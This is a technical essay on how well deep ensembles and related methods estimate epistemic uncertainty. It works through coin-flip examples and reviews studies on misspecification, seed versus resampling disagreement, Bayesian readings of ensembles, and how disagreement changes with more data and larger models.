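The Jensen proof still holds when the model is misspecified, because it concerns only averages under the model. But there is no longer a population of real processes, like the imaginary mint, for which those averages are correct. Take the normal model with known variance 1 and a standard normal prior. Its predictive variance after $n$ observations is $1 + 1/(n+1)$, whatever the observations are. If the real data have a standard deviation of 3, the predictive variance still falls from 1.09 after ten observations towards 1, as the theorem implies, but the expected squared error stays above 9, so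 the lower predictive variance is falsely reassuring.

The posterior of a misspecified model typically concentrates on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the real process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model allows only biases of 0.6 and 0.9, its posterior will concentrate on 0.6 when the coin is fair. The predictive entropy then settles at 0.673 nats instead of the fair coin's 0.693.

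A model that is wrong about how flips depend on each other also gets the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty wrong. Suppose a coin repeats its previous result 90% of the time and lands heads half the time overall. A model of independent flips treats 1,000 flips as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence and ends with a standard deviation of about 0.016 for the long-run frequency. The frequency in 1,000 real flips has a standard deviation of 0.047, about three times as large, so the model understates the variance of that frequency by a factor of nine. It also overstates the irreducible uncertainty, as the frequency counter did with alternating tosses. Its estimate is 0.693 nats per flip, while a model that uses the previous flip would reach 0.325.

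Misspecification remains a problem even without a prior and likelihood. Fong and colleagues describe it as an open question for martingale posteriors in general, though they report good properties for the version based on observed frequencies, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. That version would do no better than the uniform prior on the sticky coin, because the probabilities in Pólya's urn don't depend on the order in which earlier balls were drawn.

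## Deep ensembles: what disagreement between separately trained networks measures

The posterior for a coin takes one line of algebra. For a neural network with millions of weights nobody can compute the exact posterior, and good approximations are expensive. Deep ensembles do without the posterior altogether. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned what had been a trick for raising accuracy into a method for estimating uncertainty. Leaving out an optional step that trains on slightly altered inputs, their recipe is:

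1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and a training loss, such as log loss, that is lowest on average for the true probabilities.
2. Give each of $M$ copies its own random starting weights. The default is five copies.
3. Train every copy separately on the whole dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Average the $M$ predicted distributions with equal weights.

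Write $p_m$ for the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ for the average. Member disagreement is then

$$H[\bar p] - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H[p_m] = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The right-hand side is the average gap between a member and the ensemble. The left-hand side is the BALD formula with networks in place of draws from a posterior, which is why people read disagreement as reducible uncertainty. If five networks put the probability that a tumour is malignant at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their disagreement is 0.050 nats by this formula, or 0.02 if measured as variance.

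Whatever the disagreement means, averaging the networks' predictions never gives a higher log loss than the average loss of the individual networks. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because log loss is convex in the prediction. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a climate-forecasting paper, calls this perhaps the most important property of deep ensembles. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a log loss of 0.959 for one network, 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten. The error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1% and then 18.7%.

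### Ten fits to the same flips

For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, the training loss at a bias of $\theta$ is $-7\log\theta - 3\log(1-\theta)$, which has a single minimum, at 0.7. Ten fits from different starts therefore all end at 0.7, and their disagreement is zero, whereas exact Bayesian updating on the same flips gave a mutual information of 0.040 nats. The disagreement would also be zero after a thousand flips, or after one. If the only flip was heads, all ten fits give heads a probability of 1, so the ensemble's total predictive uncertainty is zero too.

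The same thing happens with any model that has a single best fit. For such models, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. They found that bagging made networks' predictions worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks usually do better with more. So they dropped bagging, the only step that would have made the members' disagreement reflect how the data might have come out differently. The members differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

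Disagreement between networks trained from different seeds can still reflect a lack of data, because a network can fit the same examples in many ways. These solutions agree where the examples determine the answer and can differ elsewhere. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, show this on a small regression problem with gaps between clusters of data points. The predictions of 50 separately trained networks spread out in the gaps, much as the exact posterior's do. But the amount of disagreement also depends on how many different functions the architecture and training procedure can produce.

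### Random seeds against resampled data

How much of a network's uncertainty comes from the seed and how much from the sample is something one can measure. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, did so by putting the resampling back. Let $\hat p(D,s)$ be the prediction of a network trained on resampled data $D$ with seed $s$. Disagreement over all combinations of the two splits exactly:

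$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb E_{D,s}\,\hat p\big] - \mathbb E_D H\big[\mathbb E_s\,\hat p\big]}_{\text{resampling part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb E_D\Big[H\big[\mathbb E_s\,\hat p\big] - \mathbb E_s H\big[\hat p\big]\Big]}_{\text{seed part}}.$$

The resampling part is the disagreement that would remain after averaging predictions over every possible seed for each dataset. The seed part is the disagreement between networks trained on the same dataset. An ordinary deep ensemble measures the seed part, but on the original data rather than resampled data.

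For each task, Jain and Bates trained one ensemble on the full dataset and one on each of several resampled versions. With ten networks per ensemble and ten resamples, that made 110 networks. To avoid losing a third of the data, they resampled by giving every example a random weight. The tasks were classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images), larger photographs (ImageNet, 1.28 million), skin lesions (ISIC, 900) and news articles (AG News, 120,000). On ImageNet they had the resources for only four networks per ensemble and four resamples.

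| Task | Members | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ensemble disagreement relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble disagreement with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ratios are slopes of lines fitted across test cases. They imply that the seed part is roughly two thirds to five sixths of the total. An ordinary ensemble recovers most of the total and ranks the test cases in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates mention a 2025 regression study by Jiménez and colleagues that also found that training randomness was often the larger part.

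They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the Bayesian mutual information, and they support this with a theorem. As the number of examples $n$ grows, under their assumptions, mutual information approaches

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is approximately the sampling variance of its estimate. For a coin this is $1/(2n)$ whatever the bias. That gives 0.05 nats after ten flips and 0.005 after a hundred, against exact values of 0.040 and 0.005 for balanced flips under a uniform prior. The resampling estimate approaches the same limit. With random weights on the seven heads and three tails it comes to 0.047 nats, all of it in the resampling part, since the seed has no effect on the fit.

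The coin example also shows a gap in the argument. The theorem assumes that only one parameter setting matches the truth and that training finds the best fit. Under those assumptions the seed eventually makes no difference, so the theorem supports the resampling part but doesn't cover the seed part, which the experiments found was larger. Jain and Bates concede that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Their measurements don't depend on the theorem, but they also don't establish that seed disagreement equals the mutual information of any posterior.

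### More members or more data

Jain and Bates also draw a practical lesson, that people who want to reduce their prediction uncertainty may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data. Whether this is right depends on what one means by uncertainty. Suppose that, over all possible seeds, networks trained on a given dataset assign a patient an average probability $\mu$ of having a disease, with variance $v$. Let $q$ be the true probability. For an ensemble of $M$ members, the averages over seeds are

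$$\begin{aligned}
\text{disagreement (variance)} &= v\,(1-1/M),\\
\text{predictive variance} &= \mu(1-\mu) - v/M,\\
\text{expected squared error} &= q(1-q) + (\mu-q)^2 + v/M.
\end{aligned}$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, $v = 0.02$ and $q = 0.6$, the figures are:

| Members | Disagreement | Predictive variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.270 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.206 | 0.254 |
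| 10 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.252 |
| unlimited | 0.020 | 0.210 | 0.250 |

Adding networks to an ensemble lowers its error but raises its predictive uncertainty, because a single network is overconfident and averaging partly corrects this. It doesn't reduce the disagreement between networks, which small ensembles underestimate. The extra networks remove the error that comes from the particular random seeds used, and ten networks already remove 90% of it.

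The ImageNet losses follow this pattern closely. If the excess loss is proportional to $1/M$, extrapolating from the losses for one and five members gives 0.790 for ten members and a floor of about 0.77 for an unlimited ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured 0.789 for ten. Getting below such a floor requires changing $\mu$, the prediction averaged over all seeds, which takes more data or a better model.

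More data can also change $v$. As the examples rule out more functions, the networks may come to agree, and then data reduce the seed part as well as the resampling part. Jain and Bates trained on one dataset size per task, so their split measures where the disagreement came from at that size, not how more data would change it. Their advice is sound for someone with one or two networks and a fixed dataset, but someone who already has ten would gain little from adding more.

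### Disagreement that shrinks without new data

Because of the $v/M$ term, if each member in the example is itself a sub-ensemble of ten networks, the variance between members falls from 0.02 to 0.002, although no data has been added. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The total disagreement among all the networks splits into disagreement between the sub-ensembles and disagreement within them. As the sub-ensembles grow, their averages converge on the same prediction, and the disagreement between them goes to zero.

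Kirsch fitted small networks to four points from a noisy sine curve and grouped them into ten sub-ensembles of between 1 and 64 members each. Disagreement between the groups fell steadily as group size increased, even far from the four points, where the data barely constrain the curve. A second experiment used 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, so a useful measure of ignorance should be high on them. Grouping the same 24 networks into fewer, larger sub-ensembles lowered the disagreement on these photographs and gradually made disagreement a less reliable way to distinguish them from ordinary test images.

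Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath reported in 2024 that disagreement declines as networks grow. Kirsch suspects that an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles, because each layer averages over many units. Kirsch reproduced the decline in ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits. Disagreement fell as the layers became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. It also fell on pictures of clothing, even though the networks had never seen any. Disagreement still separated clothing from digits, and did so slightly better in the wider networks. A user who only ranks cases by disagreement might therefore not notice the decline, but it would mislead anyone who reads the value as a measure of how much uncertainty more data could remove.

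To test the explanation, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of weights. The sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the procedure chose the sets to be as different as possible while still fitting the training data. Kirsch treats both the internal averaging and a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks as hypotheses. In that theory, every initialization leads to the same function under suitable conditions, one of which is that the untrained network's output is negligible.

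Architecture can suppress disagreement in ordinary-sized networks as well. Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items, such as road junctions or atoms in a molecule. The usual kind updates its description of each item by combining it with the descriptions of neighbouring items. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five on eight datasets and found that the members made nearly identical predictions. In classification, the ensemble assigned the correct labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image benchmarks. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results.

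On a dataset of traffic speeds, the networks agreed more closely than they should have, so the ensemble understated its uncertainty. Its log loss was 2.39, barely better than a single network's 2.51 and far worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same bell curve everywhere. A Bayesian version of the network reached 1.32, and a Gaussian process designed for graphs reached 0.98.

The members had not found the same weights, since averaging their weights into one network generally made it worse. They had found different weights that compute almost the same function. Vieira and colleagues explain this with a bound. Measure the roughness of a set of predictions by summing the squared differences between linked items. If the networks fit the training labels exactly and their expected roughness is at most $\rho$, the total variance between members is at most

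$$\frac{\rho - \mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the least roughness that fits the labels and $\lambda$ is small when some items are poorly connected to labelled ones. Take three items in a row, with labels 0 and 1 at the ends. The smoothest prediction for the middle is 0.5, with a roughness of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, and here $\lambda = 2$. If the architecture keeps the expected roughness below 0.6, the variance in the middle cannot exceed $0.1/2 = 0.05$, whether or not smoothness is true of the world. The bound takes $\rho$ as given and leaves out the details of training, so it cannot explain why the Bayesian version did better. It does show how a shared assumption can produce agreement that looks like knowledge.

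### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

If the members of an ensemble were draws from a posterior, the guarantees of exact Bayesian updating would apply to their disagreement, including that it falls on average as data arrive. Researchers have disputed since the method appeared whether the members are posterior draws.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called deep ensembles non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is true and gives weight to several only until the data reveal which. They argued that an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which helps when none of them is true. Suppose a model allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, and the coin is fair. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the posterior favours 0.8 by about a million to one, while an average with fixed equal weights predicts 0.5, which is correct.

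Wilson and Izmailov reply that deep ensembles differ from that combination because every member has the same architecture and is fitted to the same data. Training therefore aims every member at the same best hypothesis, and the ensemble should collapse onto it as the posterior does. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) makes the same argument. The argument holds for the two-valued coin, since ten maximum-likelihood fits to those 100 flips would all give 0.8. Wilson and Izmailov view a deep ensemble as an approximate Bayesian average whose few points lie at separate peaks of the posterior, where the predictions differ most. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) derives the usual ensemble formulas from this approximation.

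The trouble is the weight that each peak receives. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, treat both methods as ways of choosing a distribution $Q$ over network weights by minimising

$$\int \ell(\theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \lambda\,D(Q,P).$$

The solution is the Bayesian posterior when $\ell$ is the negative log likelihood, $P$ is the prior, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda = 1$. Deep ensembles correspond to $\lambda = 0$, which drops the prior. Wild and colleagues prove that, when the loss has separate local minima, the probability that a member ends at a given minimum is the share of random starts that lead there, regardless of how well that minimum fits the data.

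Suppose half the starts lead to each of two minima, and one minimum makes the data 20 times as probable as the other. If the prior gives them equal weight, Bayesian inference gives the better one 95% of the weight, and 99.75% after a second batch of data favors it by the same factor. The ensemble stays evenly split for as long as both minima exist and attract equal shares of the starts. Its members therefore still disagree after the evidence has settled which minimum is better, whereas in the ten-flip example they agreed while much was still uncertain. Larger ensembles don't help, because they only estimate the wrong proportions more accurately. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) also warns that exploring several peaks does not guarantee sampling from the right distribution, and changes the training so that members push each other apart.

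The approximation could still be good in practice. In Wilson and Izmailov's regression problem, the ensemble's predictions were closer to those of a near-exact posterior than were the predictions of variational inference, a standard approximation that here covered only one peak. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) made the comparison on realistic networks, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference, which takes a great deal of computation but samples from the true posterior if run for long enough. The ensembles' predictions were again closer to the reference than those of standard variational inference, but they still differed from it.

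Being closer to the posterior doesn't reliably improve predictions, either. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with two versions that provably sample from the solution of their own objective, and none of the three was consistently best on eight regression datasets. They attribute this to a network's loss having far more minima than an ensemble has members. Each member settles in a different minimum, so the ensemble is too small to reflect the correct proportion of members in each one. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large plain ensembles generally match or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data. The Bayesian ensembles did better on unfamiliar data, but this improvement came with worse performance on familiar data.

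Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the Bayesian reading differently. Empirical Bayes uses the data to choose the prior instead of fixing it beforehand, and here the chosen prior is the one under which the observed data are most probable. That probability is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it is highest when the prior puts all its mass on parameter values with the maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the same at all those values, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is such a distribution. They conclude that it performs exact Bayesian averaging, and that this doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who held the prior fixed.

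The proof is correct, but by the same reasoning a single network at the maximum likelihood is exactly Bayesian, so the result cannot explain why five networks predict better than one. For the ten flips, the learned prior puts all its probability on a bias of 0.7. This makes the observed sequence 2.9 times as probable as it is under the uniform prior and leaves no uncertainty about the bias. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe such priors as probably too strong. They also cite work by Taiga Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger network as accurate as an ensemble also matches the ensemble's uncertainty estimates, which suggests that the benefit comes more from accuracy than from diversity.

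Expected uncertainty reduction depends on how the ensemble changes from one dataset to the next. A Bayesian who treated the ensemble as a posterior would reweight the members according to how well they predicted the new data. Suppose two equally weighted members give a patient probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the next case, with identical features, turns out positive. The weights become 9 to 5 and the prediction rises from 0.70 to 0.76. After a negative case, the weights would be 1 to 5 and the prediction 0.57. On average, under the ensemble's own probabilities, the prediction stays at 0.70 and the predictive variance falls from 0.210 to 0.202, as the theorem for exact updating guarantees. But practitioners discard the old members and train new ones on the enlarged dataset. In empirical Bayes terms, they learn a new prior each time, and that guarantee holds only for a fixed prior.

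## Neural networks retrained on growing datasets

Only experiments can show how retraining on more data changes the disagreement between networks. Fellaji and colleagues ran such experiments in the same paper in which they prove that mutual information falls on average under exact updating. They expected average disagreement to fall as the training set grows, and to rise with the size of the network because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

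They used three collections of small images, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). The training sets ranged from 0.5% of the available images to all of them (240 to 48,000 for MNIST), and each set contained all the smaller ones. The networks had two hidden layers, with between 128 and 2,048 units in the first and half as many in the second. For SVHN and CIFAR10, the networks took as input features that a larger, pretrained network had extracted from each image.

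Besides deep ensembles of ten networks, the experiment tested two methods that take less compute because they need only one trained network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random share of the units, here 30%, during training and again at prediction time, so twenty passes through the network give twenty different predictions. The dropout rate is the same for every dataset, so disagreement among the predictions can fall only if training makes them less sensitive to which units are off.

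Evidential deep learning trains a network to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes. For the coin with seven heads in ten flips, the ideal output would be the 8 and 4 of $\mathrm{Beta}(8,4)$. But the network learns these numbers by minimising a loss, and nothing ensures that they reflect how many similar examples it has seen. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) summarises earlier analyses, which found that the strength of the regularization largely determines the reported uncertainty.

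The table gives the percentage of steps to the next larger dataset at which average disagreement on the test images fell.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 88% | 92% |

Each percentage is out of 60 steps, made up of 12 increases in dataset size for each of five network sizes. Each increase was by a factor of about 1.6. On CIFAR10, the deep ensembles' disagreement therefore fell at only 25 of the 60 steps. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, made dropout do worse on all three collections.

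These counts don't include the size of each change, but a companion experiment shows where the rises occur. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, on growing subsets of CIFAR10. Disagreement among the copies rose until the subsets reached about a thousand images, then fell. With simpler networks on the same photographs, disagreement was unexpectedly low when a large network had few training images, which is the "hole" of the title. In those cases, the networks disagreed even less about house numbers, which they had never seen, than about ordinary test photographs, so using disagreement to detect unfamiliar images would have worked worse than chance.

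Disagreement almost never rose with network size. For deep ensembles, moving to the next larger network raised it in none of 52 comparisons on MNIST, nine on SVHN and eight on CIFAR10. The theory behind this expectation is weaker, however. Fellaji and colleagues derive it for a Bayesian linear regression with $p$ uncorrelated features and $n$ examples, where the average reducible variance is

$$\frac{p}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2},$$

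with $\sigma_0^2$ the prior variance of each coefficient and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. This grows with $p$ and shrinks with $n$. For other models, they can prove only that a larger model has at least as much mutual information as its submodels do on average, weighted by the posterior.

A particular submodel can have far more mutual information than the larger model that contains it. Suppose a coin has a bias of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, which gives a mutual information of 0.368 nats. A larger model that adds a 90% probability that the coin is fair has a mutual information of only 0.037 nats. A method may therefore be behaving as a Bayesian would even if its disagreement doesn't rise with model size.

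### Whether the approximation is at fault

Fellaji and colleagues argue that an exact posterior would satisfy the data principle on average, so the violations must come from a poor approximation to the posterior. They attribute the poor approximation to the randomness of training, which leaves each network at a different local optimum. Their argument uses average disagreement over the test images as an estimate of the average in the theorem.

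The theorem averages over the labels that the model itself predicts for the new training images. The experiment instead averages over test images, and the new training images have their real labels. Those labels are the same for every test image, so averaging over more test images does not bring the result closer to the theorem's average.

With real data, mutual information can rise on average even if the posterior is exact and the model contains the truth, as the variance did for the fair coin. For example, the coin's bias is again either 0.9 or 0.1, but the prior now gives 0.9 a probability of 90%, and the true bias is 0.1. Averaged over real flips, mutual information goes from 0.146 nats to 0.333 after one flip, 0.145 after two and 0.105 after three. The initial belief is confident and wrong, so the first flip creates doubt that later flips resolve. Mutual information rose and fell in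 the same way on CIFAR10.

Fellaji and colleagues also suggest that, with few images, the networks agree because the prior, or the regularization that plays its role, makes their outputs similar. This explanation does not involve the approximation, so an exact posterior with such a prior could have the same hole. The approximation is still a likely cause, since ensemble members do not occur in the proportions that a posterior requires, but the violations alone are not enough to establish this.

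A better test would apply Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact method available for networks, to the same nested datasets. It was the reference method in the earlier comparison of ensembles with posteriors. It treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, follows its motion over a landscape that is lower where the posterior density is higher, and records where it ends up. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* needed hundreds of specialised processors to run it on realistic networks.

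The method is practical on a small problem. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, applied it to a network with two hidden layers of 32 units that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Disagreement fell steadily as the training set grew from 100 to a million points in 12 sizes. The result fits the view that disagreement falls steadily with more data when the posterior is better, but the problem has two input features and a simple boundary, so it cannot explain what went wrong on CIFAR10.

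### Restoring the trend with a conflictual loss

If ensemble members agree too much when data are scarce, one can train them to disagree. Fellaji and colleagues assign each of the ten networks a favourite class $c$ and minimise

$$L_c(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\big[\log P(y\mid x,\theta) + \lambda \log P(c\mid x,\theta)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. This conflictual loss has the same effect as adding one fake example of class $c$ for every 20 real ones. Disagreement then fell at 100%, 97% and 98% of the steps to a larger dataset. It also rose at 96% to 100% of the steps to a larger network, although the loss was not designed for that, and Fellaji and colleagues could not explain it.

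The new ensemble's predictions were no worse than the plain ensemble's. On CIFAR10, accuracy averaged over the whole grid was 61.8%, against 61.6% for the plain ensemble, and the Brier score, a squared-error measure of predicted probabilities, improved from 0.589 to 0.528. But average disagreement was five times as high on CIFAR10 and about 17 times as high on MNIST. Either the plain ensemble's disagreement greatly understates reducible uncertainty or the new ensemble's overstates it, and the trend does not show which.

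A coin example shows that the new values cannot be right in general. After seven heads in ten flips, the member of the conflictual ensemble that favours heads fits a bias of $7.5/10.5 = 0.714$, and the one that favours tails fits $7/10.5 = 0.667$. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, they fit the same values, because the number of fake flips grows in proportion to the number of real ones. Their disagreement is 0.0013 nats both times. This understates the uncertainty after ten flips, when the exact posterior's mutual information is 0.040 nats, and overstates it after 1,000, when the mutual information is 0.0005 nats.

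For an unambiguous image in one of ten classes, the same calculation gives 0.099 nats of disagreement even with unlimited data, if every network minimises its loss exactly. All of this disagreement comes from the fake labels. Using a fixed number of fake examples would avoid the problem, but the variance between the coin's two members would then shrink as $1/n^2$, faster than the posterior variance, which shrinks as $1/n$.

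Since disagreement on the coin doesn't fall, the fall in the networks must come from how they generalise. A plausible reason is that they can learn to lean towards one class from a few images but need many to tell the classes apart. If so, the disagreement indicates how far the real labels have overridden the artificial preference. That can be a useful signal of ignorance, though it wasn't consistently better than the plain ensemble's. It was better at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones on CIFAR10 and SVHN but worse on MNIST, and it was slightly to moderately worse at identifying misclassified images on all three.

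In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) independently tested the loss on artificial data with known class probabilities. They trained on 250 to 10,000 points in a plane and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predictions. On test points from the same distribution, average uncertainty fell or stayed constant for conflictual ensembles, plain ensembles, dropout and two non-neural Bayesian methods. It rose for evidential networks, which had performed well in Fellaji and colleagues' tests.

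Grefsrud and colleagues also tested points 700 to 1,000 units from the centre, far outside the data, where nearly all the training points lay within about 30 units. In the main experiment, the conflictual ensemble, the plain ensemble and dropout all gave one class a probability near 1 at these distant points, with an uncertainty near zero. With no data nearby, a uniform prior on the class probability has a standard deviation of 0.289. They attribute the problem to the networks' standard activation function, which makes the outputs linear far from the data, so every member extrapolates to an extreme. Biasing the members toward different classes does not change this.

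Researchers now routinely test whether a new method's uncertainty falls as training data grows. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) applies this test to MoDEX, a method related to evidential learning, and reports that uncertainty on a fixed CIFAR10 test set falls with larger training subsets. The paper concludes only that the estimates are useful for comparing cases, and this kind of test can support little more.

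### Cold posteriors and the level of uncertainty

The test is weak because very different levels of uncertainty can follow the same trend. For example, a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior density raised to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1, and then rescaled. Several researchers found that neural networks predict better with it. With a uniform prior, this amounts to counting every observation $1/T$ times. At $T=0.1$, seven heads in ten flips have the effect of 70 in 100, and $\mathrm{Beta}(8,4)$ becomes $\mathrm{Beta}(71,31)$. The posterior variance of the coin's bias drops from 0.0171 to 0.0021 with no new flips.

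After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the ordinary variance is 0.00021 and the cold one is 0.000021. Both have fallen by a factor of roughly a hundred, so both pass the trend test, but the ordinary posterior implies ten times as much reducible uncertainty. If the cold posterior predicted better, the ordinary one would be a questionable standard for judging other methods. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found little sign of this effect with accurate sampling and attributed it largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image.

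Jiménez and colleagues checked the level of uncertainty by comparing each method with repetitions of the whole study. They used an artificial regression problem, so they could draw as many datasets as they liked. They trained ten networks on each of 20 datasets and used the variance across all 200 networks as a reference. A deep ensemble trained on one dataset gave less uncertainty than this reference, as did every other method they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data. Some Bayesian methods gave more uncertainty when data were scarce, but Jiménez and colleagues attributed this to those methods' failure to fit the data.

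### Replications on larger models

Fellaji and colleagues left open whether their results for small two-layer networks extend to other architectures. Rosso and colleagues trained several larger networks, including residual networks and vision transformers, on growing subsets of image collections. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on modular addition. For most combinations of network and method, disagreement fell roughly as a power of the dataset size.

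This need not contradict the earlier results, because the CIFAR10 subsets for the residual networks started at 12,500 images (25% of the training set), well above the thousand or so at which disagreement had stopped rising. Even in this range, however, disagreement rose with more data when Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. They also found that among residual networks, disagreement rose with network size under one approximate Bayesian method and stayed nearly flat under dropout, while among vision transformers it fell with size.

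In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared pairs of similar models from several public families and trained their own small models that predict text character by character. They measured the spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. It fell in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, so using ten times as many parameters reduces the spread by 17% to 37%. This confirms at a much larger scale that disagreement shrinks as networks grow.

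Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do not regard this as paradoxical. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of the ensemble and $E$ the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{reducible loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{shared error}}.$$

The shared error consists of mistakes that averaging does not remove and disagreement cannot reveal. In their fits, this error falls faster than the spread as models grow. Larger models therefore have less reducible loss, and the spread makes up a larger share of it. That share depends on $E$, which they can only estimate.

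More training data had little effect on the spread. In the character models, the spread barely changed once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter, although standard scaling laws imply that loss continues to fall with more data. Using the spread as a forecast would therefore mean expecting each further batch of text to reduce loss by the same amount.

Fine-tuning can hide the effect of data in another way. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, on subsets of two question datasets and found the same uncertainty whatever the subset's size. They suspect that the enormous amount of pretraining data had already determined most of the model's behaviour. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much shared training reduces the diversity of models. Their fitted law implies that models which share the first half of their training have 63% less spread than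 fully independent ones. When copies of a late checkpoint differed only in small add-on weight matrices, a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources, their spread was two to four times smaller than when training continued on all the weights.

They also tried to force diversity with a penalty on agreement. Spread rose at every model size, but the individual models got worse, which largely cancelled the extra benefit of averaging them. Part of the added "uncertainty" was therefore error caused by the penalty. The conflictual loss did not reduce accuracy on images, but both results show that a training objective can directly set how much models disagree.

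### Predicted and realised reductions

A forecast of reducible uncertainty should match how far uncertainty falls when the data arrive. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* cites two small-data studies as evidence against the BALD score, one by Lisa Wimmer and colleagues (2023) and one by Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024). In both, the score was far off.

For example, suppose an ensemble trained on a few hundred images has a predictive entropy of 1.5 nats and a disagreement of 0.1 nats. The usual decomposition implies that 1.4 nats will remain. But people can classify most such images with confidence, so after enough training the entropy might be 0.05 nats. It would then have fallen by 1.45 nats, over 14 times the forecast of 0.1. Neither study met the conditions under which the disagreement score is the best estimate of the long-run fall, so the comparison tests common practice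 more than the theory.

The missing reduction is in the so-called aleatoric term. Under exact updating, this term stays constant on average over the model's own data, but Rosso and colleagues found that it often fell as real training sets grew. Jiménez and colleagues identify one cause in their regression problem, where part of the curve oscillates quickly and has almost no noise. The ensemble members all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, and their noise estimates included the resulting error. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member is off by the same 0.5, each estimates a noise variance of $0.01 + 0.5^2 = 0.26$. The members agree perfectly, so the forecast reduction is zero, but enough data to reveal the curve would cut the variance by 0.25.

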